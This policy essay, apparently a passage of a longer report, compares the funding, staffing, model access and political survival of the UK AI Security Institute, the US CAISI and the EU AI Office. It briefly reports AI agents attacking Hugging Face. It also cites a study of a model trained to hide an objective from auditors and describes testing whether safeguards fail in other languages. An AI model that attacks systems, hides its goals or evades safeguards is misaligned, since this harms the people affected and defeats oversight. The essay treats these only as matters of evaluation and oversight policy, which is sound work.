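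Pessimists reply that even with more money, the state would still depend on the industry for staff and models. The best testers often trained at AI companies and may go back to them, and the companies own the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but point out that its work before a model's release relies on developers' goodwill.

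### What the institutes have to spend

AISI is the best-funded institute that tests frontier models. DSIT, the now-dissolved science ministry that ran it at the time, published AISI's planned budget up to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025) and the size of its technical staff (DSIT, 2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported the American institute's budget, and Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reported the figures that an Australian Senate committee heard. CFG collected the EU and Canadian budgets in 2024.

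| Body | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 | More than 100 technical staff |
| US centre | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan | Less than a third of AISI's |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Researchers stay at universities or the National Research Council |
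| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years, including A$3.5 million in 2025/26 | Still recruiting in mid-2026 |

The Commission moved the EU office's start-up money from other budgets, so that figure is a poor guide to the office's current spending. Its headcount is also hard to compare with AISI's, because many of its staff enforce the AI Act rather than test models.

AISI's budget stays at £60 million for four years, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. DSIT described this as funding to maintain current operations. But testing may well become more expensive, because longer and more complicated tasks need more computing power.

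According to Computer Weekly, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon told the House of Lords that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion this year. That is roughly 8,000 times AISI's budget. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because much of the companies' money pays for data centres that a tester does not need to match. Researchers can also run openly downloadable models on Britain's public computers, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

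### Six times the money, or eight?

Published comparisons differ on how much more money AISI has than the US centre. ABC News puts AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding.

ABC News and Transformer start from different figures for the American centre's funding. ABC News uses the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The centre receives the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million this year.

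At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, which is eight times $10 million but only 5.3 times the $15 million that includes the loan. The £66 million that AISI had in 2025/26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. "Almost six" therefore fits the earlier British budget better, although Transformer does not show its calculation.

Transformer's figure is the better guide to what the centre can spend this year, but the ABC News figure is more useful for judging what it can plan for, because a manager can't safely offer a permanent job with money that runs out after two years.

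The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many people, so it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. It can spend the extra money on computing power and grants to outside researchers.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in the United States that year at about $315,000 to $340,000, not including shares. Research engineers do similar work in both places, writing code, running experiments on models and interpreting the results. AISI's top salary is worth about $193,000, so someone who left Anthropic for that job would give up about two-fifths of their salary, as well as any new shares.

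American officials face a similar gap. Ordinary federal pay scales stopped at $195,200 in 2025. That December, the Trump administration announced a Tech Force that would hire technologists for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

Pay rules probably limit AISI more than its total budget does. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of its annual budget. Paying them $330,000 each would cost about £25 million before pensions and taxes, and AISI could afford that by cutting other spending. At the US centre, paying 30 people that salary would cost $9.9 million, almost all the money Congress gives the centre in a year.

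Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee in July that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to bring them in for "tours of duty". A researcher might spend two years in government before returning to a company or university. She would arrive with recent knowledge but leave soon after learning how officials make decisions. If she hoped to go back to an AI company, she would also have a reason not to annoy it.

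Governments can also borrow staff from other employers. British civil servants must normally win their jobs in open competition, but the Civil Service Commission allows exceptions for secondments and other short appointments. DSIT used an Expert Exchange Programme to bring in outsiders and set up a team to find AI specialists. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow people from universities and non-profits for up to four years, but not from ordinary companies.

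These routes have worked better than the salaries would suggest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. The US centre employs Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Some people accept less money because they think the work matters, and an institute can let them examine models from several rival companies. Retaining staff is a separate problem, and ABC News reported that people have been leaving the US centre.

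Rules on shares can deter the people an institute most wants to hire. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in government decisions that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. A former OpenAI researcher with valuable shares in the company might have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company she understands best. Selling may be difficult if the shares are not publicly traded.

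The British government can also delay a senior official's move to industry, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years. A long ban would reassure the public, but researchers who expect to return to industry might then refuse government jobs. Strict limits seem better suited to people who negotiate model access or approve reports, and lighter ones to junior engineers.

### What voluntary agreements provide

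Under a voluntary agreement, a developer usually lets an institute query a new model shortly before its release. The developer may also provide a version without safeguards, so testers can find out what the model can do when it does not refuse. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given the British and American institutes unprotected models, internal documents and early versions of its safeguards.

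An experiment by Anthropic researchers earlier that year suggests how much depth of access can matter. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. Four teams are too few to show how often this would happen, but an institute with shallow access should be cautious about reporting that it found nothing.

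The public usually learns about the results from both the company, which decides what to put in the document it releases with the model, and AISI, which publishes its own account without confidential details. Outsiders can rarely check who had the final say, because governments have published few of the terms. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the web page section on the US centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The removal made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company was keeping its promises, but it is not evidence that the agreements ended, because the centre went on testing models.

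When a company refuses access, AISI can only ask again, wait for the public version or complain. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had not given the institute the pre-release access that the government had announced at Bletchley.

### Seventeen days without American models

By June 2026 AISI appeared to have strong access to new models. Parallel Parliament records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before their release. Three months later Anthropic did not provide AISI with Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, described this as the second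 time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

British access to new models depended on the American government as well as on goodwill. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. AISI regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that it could no longer take access for granted.

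The interruption was serious but limited. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. A longer ban would have been harder to overcome, even with a British law requiring access. If the US government turned its request into an order, an American company would have to break American law or risk losing the right to sell in Britain.

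A skilled institute has some bargaining power. In 2024 some companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work, although CFG called this evidence anecdotal. Developers also have a practical reason to invite good testers if they want to learn about dangerous flaws before criminals find them.

AISI could also continue some of its work without the companies' permission. Testers can examine an open model and its weights for as long as they like. But open models trail closed ones, so testers would learn about a new danger several months late.

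### The AI Office can demand access

The EU AI Office can obtain information and model access without companies' voluntary cooperation. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company that has placed a general-purpose model on the EU market. It can also evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access for the evaluation through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

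A company that refuses documents or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine on that scale gives the company a much stronger reason to cooperate than AISI can offer.

The AI Office's powers are less clear for unreleased models than for released ones, so a voluntary agreement may still let testers examine a model earlier. A company can challenge the office's request in court or answer it with thousands of pages that reveal little. The office therefore needs people who can tell whether an answer is complete.

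The European Commission's AI Office was slow to hire technical experts at first. CFG found that 104 days after the office's launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit, while the US AI Safety Institute had hired Paul Christiano within 74 days. Those figures date from 2024, and the office has grown since. But a legal right to inspect source code would be of little use to the Commission if it could not hire people who can interpret the code.

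### How companies could influence their testers

Capture could happen when people change jobs. In September the House of Commons science committee raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who chairs ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what checks the government had made and how it would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information.

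Clifford does not work for AISI, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop a research programme with ARIA. If ministers took that advice, his case would become more relevant to AI testing. The usual safeguard is to keep someone with a conflict of interest out of particular decisions. That works for an engineer who used to work at one company, but it is harder to do for the chair of an agency that funds AI research across many fields.

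Job moves between AI companies and government institutes are well documented, but there is much weaker evidence that they have changed an institute's findings. Former company employees may be better at spotting an evasive answer because they know how the work is done. A rule against hiring them would remove one risk of capture but leave the government with fewer people able to challenge the companies.

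An institute that relies on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid criticizing the companies that grant it. AISI's public record shows little sign of this, since it has published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, outsiders cannot see which tests its managers chose not to run. A legal right of access would help, because a company could no longer punish criticism by refusing access.

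Companies also influence what testers know and choose to study. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. As announced in December 2025, the partnership included shared access to models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. Researchers could learn a great deal from this work, but they might become reluctant to criticise a method they had helped to develop. AISI could reduce that risk by assigning formal evaluations of DeepMind's models to people outside the joint project.

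OpenAI's lobbying for more support for the US centre is harder to interpret. The company may want competent testing, but it may also prefer a friendly voluntary tester to a regulator with the AI Office's powers. Legislators can increase the budget without knowing OpenAI's motive, but they should not let the company choose how the centre spends the money.

### What poorer states can do

Most governments could not afford an institute like AISI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. No African country hosted a dedicated institute.

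A proposed five-point plan would create a shared African AI Safety Institute. It also includes protection for the people most vulnerable to AI's effects, public education and an annual forum under the African Union. An early warning system would use tests in more than 25 African languages.

Sharing the cost would make the institute much more realistic. If 20 governments each paid $500,000 a year, it would have $10 million, as much as Congress gives the US centre. The members would still have to agree on where to put it and what to test first. One government might want work on fake audio before an election, while another might be more worried about medical advice in local languages.

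A new African institute might struggle to obtain unreleased models, because it would have less bargaining power than AISI. But it could run many of the tests that Segun and colleagues want on public models. Its researchers could use AISI's free Inspect software to check whether a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa or Amharic. Foreign institutes are less likely to look for that flaw, and the developers would have reason to fix it.

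In November 2026 Burnham's government offered AISI's expertise to other countries, but Britain's recent agreements have mostly been with rich ones. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information about risks, as well as possible staff exchanges and joint evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* promises to share good practice in testing. According to Asianet Newsable's *India and UK Can Spearhead Global Future of AI Through Cooperation*, Narayan said in a December interview that Britain and India could "do a lot more together" on AI security, but he did not announce an agreement between the two countries' institutes.

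For a poorer country, paid training places and computing time would probably be more useful than another document on good practice. AISI could also help adapt its tests to local languages. It could not share an unreleased model without the company's agreement, and the American government might object.

China may become another source of help. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The study used public information to assess 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. It calls for shared tools, standard methods and public case studies that more countries could use.

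Its contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They may have useful technical knowledge, but their companies sell AI or computing services. Segun and colleagues worry about foreign control of Africa's digital infrastructure, and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in data centres there. An African institute could protect itself by using open tests from several countries and investigating any model that passed one set of tests but failed another.

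### Evidence from a real dispute

A technical dispute would help show whether a state's experts are good enough to challenge a company, which budgets and headcounts cannot do. Suppose AISI finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a toxin, and the developer insists that the instructions would not work. If independent chemists with security clearance confirm AISI's finding, the state will have shown that its experts can catch a developer's mistake.

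Most of AISI's known successes are easier cases, in which its testers find a way around a safeguard and can demonstrate it, so the developer has little reason to argue. An institute could publish how many of its findings companies disputed each year and how each dispute ended. If outside experts regularly sided with the companies, the optimists would have overestimated the state's skill. A year without disputes would be harder to interpret, because the testers might have avoided difficult subjects.

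Governments could also run an experiment without waiting for a dispute. Independent researchers could plant known flaws in several models, then give a company's team and the state's team the same access and two weeks to find them. The difference in their results would measure skill. The researchers could then repeat the exercise with new flaws, giving the state's team only its usual access under a voluntary agreement. If the state's team found eight of ten flaws with full access but only three with its usual access, hiring more testers would not make up for the missing access.

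## Which bodies survive a change of government or of priorities?

Assembling a team that can find the flaws in a frontier model can take years. A new government can waste that effort by closing the team's institute, giving it different work, or letting its best testers leave. Whether the institute, its remit and its staff have survived are therefore separate questions.

An institute can keep its budget or remit and still lose expertise. Suppose it has 30 people studying biological weapons and ten studying bias. If a minister moves the ten to work on fraud, the budget and headcount stay the same, but nobody is left to check whether a ministry's new benefits software treats women unfairly. If 20 of the weapons specialists leave for AI companies instead, the remit stays the same, but the institute can do much less of the work. The Alan Turing Institute kept its grant in 2025 while a minister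 pushed it towards defence, so its accounts alone would not have shown the change.

The British and American institutes have both outlasted the governments that founded them, though neither still has "safety" in its name.

### AISI drops bias and free speech

A change of ruling party did AISI little harm. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute the Conservatives had founded, at first under the same name. Seven months later, the same government changed the institute's remit, and Peter Kyle announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

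Kyle's officials gave security as the main reason. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, they said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". They also expected the change to raise public confidence in AI and so encourage businesses to adopt it.

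Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, recalled that Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, had promised it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. By that standard, the government had narrowed the remit. But Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. If few of its researchers were working on bias, dropping the subject changed AISI's mandate more than its daily work. It continued to test for weapons risks, weak safeguards and loss of control.

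AISI has since outlasted another prime minister and the ministry it belonged to, although no statute establishes it. Ministers of both parties have wanted the institute, and so far their support has been enough to keep it open. A minister who did not want it could close it about as easily as Kyle renamed it.

### Three names for the US centre

The American institute faced a more hostile change of government. The Republican Party's 2024 platform called President Biden's executive order on AI dangerous, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked the order within a week of returning to office, but the institute stayed open. In late May 2025 officials were planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed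 Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The complaint is odd, because the institute had almost no power to limit anyone. CAISI also kept many of the institute's tasks, including signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

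The administration did add some work, asking CAISI to look for back doors (hidden ways into a system) in foreign models, and the centre later compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to MeriTalk. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task could conflict with testing. If the centre found that an American model was unsafe, a foreign government could cite the finding to support a rule that the centre's officials had to oppose.

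A body's name can be a poor guide to its work. In May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that helps it develop ways of measuring AI. NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption. Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that one of its six new task groups covers bias in generative tools and another covers chemical and biological security. American officials thus kept some work on bias after the name change, while AISI gave the subject up. It is hard to know how much this means in practice, because NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

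The centre's latest name has even less to do with its work. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, the stated reason was that official language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities". By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

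The order covers official communications and other non-statutory documents, and for now it keeps the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If Congress had already put the centre's name in a statute, Trump could not have changed it there, though he could still have changed the website.

Losing staff would damage the centre more than losing a name. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The White House had also removed a director and reportedly halted most publication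 over the year. The centre still had its place in NIST and its $10 million from Congress, but it had much less to offer anyone outside the administration.

### How Congress closed its own technology experts

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, is the best-known test case for whether a law protects an expert body. Congress created it with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, after members had depended on the President's agencies for technical facts in disputes over supersonic aircraft and missile defence.

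The founders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) tried to keep party politics out of it. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, oversaw the office and approved its studies, most of which congressional committees had requested. For each study, the staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups, then set out options for Congress without recommending one. OTA published about 750 studies. By the mid-1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of $22 million. That is more than $45 million in today's money, about three times what the US centre can spend this year.

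In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress, including the House for the first time in 40 years. They then gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) only enough money to shut down, and it closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act, which still provides for an office, a director and a board. This is possible because in the American system an *authorisation* allows a programme to exist and often limits its spending, while a separate *appropriation*, usually passed each year, supplies the money.

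Observers have given several explanations for OTA's closure. The new majority had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA accounted for only about 1% of Congress's budget, but closing a whole agency was easy for voters to understand. Some Republicans also considered it biased, and remembered its 1980s studies that doubted President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Others complained that studies often took more than a year and arrived after the debate had moved on.

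Bias and slowness do not explain very well why OTA lost its funding in 1995. It had been slow for years, and Republicans already controlled the Senate when the missile studies began to appear, yet the office kept its funding. Several Republicans on its board defended it that year. One of them, Amo Houghton of New York, won a House vote to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final budget did not fund it.

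Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) explains OTA's weakness better. Bimber argued that OTA had stayed neutral to survive in a Congress with many competing centres of power. Neutrality made it few enemies, but it also left few members who would fight hard for it. Its main clients were committee leaders, and most of the Democrats who had led the committees lost those posts in January 1995. The drive to cut spending explains why Congress closed OTA that year.

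After OTA closed, Congress waited more than 20 years for a team of comparable size. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried out technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That team has since published studies of generative AI. Meanwhile, several European parliaments kept the offices they had modelled on OTA, including the British one, which dates from 1989.

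### The bills that would give the centre a legal basis

*Codification* means giving a body created by executive decision a basis in statute. The US centre has no such basis, as FedScoop has noted, so the administration can rename or reorganise it without asking Congress. Obernolte, who sponsors the main House bills, argues that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a brand-new agency. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has also asked Congress to authorise the centre and give it stable, long-term funding (Beard, 2025, *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research*).

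| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the centre would get | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte (Republican), Foushee (Democrat) | $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Passed the House science committee 29–0 in June 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Cantwell and Hickenlooper (Democrats), Young and Blackburn (Republicans) | A legal basis, testing duties and wider power to hire technical experts | Introduced in February 2026; a 2024 version passed committee |
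| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and higher pay for experts | Released as a draft in June 2026 |

None of these had become law by the end of November 2026. H.R. 9363, the simplest, would keep the centre at NIST, call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and leave it without regulatory power. The House Science Committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the centre.

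The sum in H.R. 9363 caps the centre's funding but does not guarantee it. Congress provided "up to" $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it authorised $20 million for next year but again appropriated only $10 million, the centre's funding would not increase. A rival House bill, H.R. 8516, would explicitly make the centre's creation "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor.

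Obernolte calls $20 million "insufficient". In committee he proposed $100 million a year, which would put the centre's funding slightly above AISI's, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet tell how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill.

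Starting small is a reasonable way to win votes, but a centre with many legal duties and too few staff could fail at most of them, which would give its opponents a better argument for closing it.

The legal basis may also be temporary. According to PRIA, a service that tracks bills, the section of H.R. 9363 that authorises the centre would expire five years after enactment. An expiry date makes Congress check whether a body is still useful, but it also helps opponents, because the authorisation lapses if Congress does nothing.

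### Should the centre leave NIST?

Some people in Washington want a bigger change. Transformer reported discussions about taking the centre out of NIST or moving it to another department. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the centre where it is and adding a federally funded AI laboratory at the Commerce Department. Kratsios instead wants the centre to concentrate on standards, because that is what NIST does well.

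A testing agency separate from NIST could set its own pay and would get a minister's attention more easily, but it would have fewer supporters. NIST has existed since 1901 and serves many industries, so a politician who attacked it would annoy people who have no interest in AI. A separate agency would be more like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress could close without disturbing anything else.

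### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the Congress that begins on 3 January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). All unfinished bills lapse that day, so the unanimous committee vote for H.R. 9363 would no longer count and its sponsors would have to start again. In late November, Obernolte still hoped that the House would act before that date to pass a bill from the summer that includes $100 million a year for the centre, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

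The new majority could well be more generous. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House already has more than two dozen members from both parties.

A larger bill could still delay codification. The draft Great American AI Act combined the centre's funding with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also limit state laws. On 19 November, Trahan published changes that would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. Obernolte had not agreed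 to them, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements for companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, but Kratsios supports writing the centre into law. A short bill that did only this would probably have a better chance than one that also settled the powers of the states.

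### What keeps an expert body alive

Support from both parties helps most when power changes hands, as it did for AISI in 2024. But a board split evenly between the parties and some loyal Republicans could not save OTA. It is also easier to get both parties to support a small voluntary centre than one that could stop a company from releasing a model.

A body is safer if people need its advice to do their own jobs. Like OTA, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, was set up by a 1970s statute and had irritated politicians of both parties. Yet in 1995 the same Republicans who closed OTA gave the budget office more work, asking it to estimate the costs that new federal laws would impose on states and businesses. Members constantly need the office because budget rules call for a cost estimate on most bills that leave a committee, whereas nobody had to read an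 OTA study before voting.

The FRONTIER Act could create a similar need for AI testers. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A secretary who expected to defend that decision in court would want evidence from the government's own experts.

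Industry can also decide how much of a body survives. In December 1994 the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, a federal body that wrote guidelines for doctors, advised against surgery for most patients with acute back pain. Some spinal surgeons campaigned for Congress to abolish it. The agency survived, but it lost about a fifth of its budget and stopped writing guidelines, and in 1999 Congress removed "policy" from its name. People who want a larger budget for the US centre welcome OpenAI's support, but that support would mean more if it continued after the centre had published a finding that stopped an OpenAI product launch.

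A crisis draws attention to the arguments of a body's supporters. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and the next day Obernolte told a House hearing that it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", as FedScoop reported. He and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the day after that, but they had published an earlier draft in June, so the attack cannot have been their original reason for the bill. Four months later Congress had neither passed it nor given CAISI a legal basis. The attack strengthened the case for existing bills but did not settle the disputes over money and state laws.

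The people who design an institute can prepare it for a change of government by recruiting sponsors from several parties and letting opposition politicians request studies, so that the next ministers have already used its work. They can also make its advice a formal part of decisions that officials must make regularly. They cannot control when a crisis happens or who wins an election, and they have less influence over industry. Testers who warn a company about a flaw before publishing it will have more goodwill there, but an institute that survived without ever upsetting a company would not be doing its job.

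### What would show that a statute protects?

OTA's closure is weaker evidence against codification than it first appears, because Congress closed OTA, and a legislature can always stop funding a body it created. The US centre's troubles in 2025 and 2026, however, came mostly from the executive. A statute could require the administration to keep a testing programme and publish results, and Congress or a court could object if officials ignored the statute.

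The United States Institute of Peace is a discouraging precedent because its founding law gave its leaders grounds to sue but did not keep its researchers at work. The law, passed in 1984, set up the institute to do research and training, and limited how many voting members of its board could come from one party. In March 2025 the Trump administration removed most of the board and dismissed nearly all the staff. A federal judge ruled this unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended her ruling in June and let the administration take control again.

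We learn little about an institute's legal protection while the government is friendly to it. South Korea's statute, for example, is untested because no minister has yet wanted to get rid of the bodies it covers. The useful evidence will come from hostile governments, and a comparison within NIST could provide some. Suppose Congress codified the US centre but not the AI consortium, and a later Commerce Secretary, responsible for both, wanted to end their work on loss of control. If the secretary stopped the consortium's work but dropped the plan for the centre after lawyers advised that it needed Congress's consent, the statute would have made a difference. If the centre kept its name and legal duties but lost its testers within a year, the statute would have protected very little.
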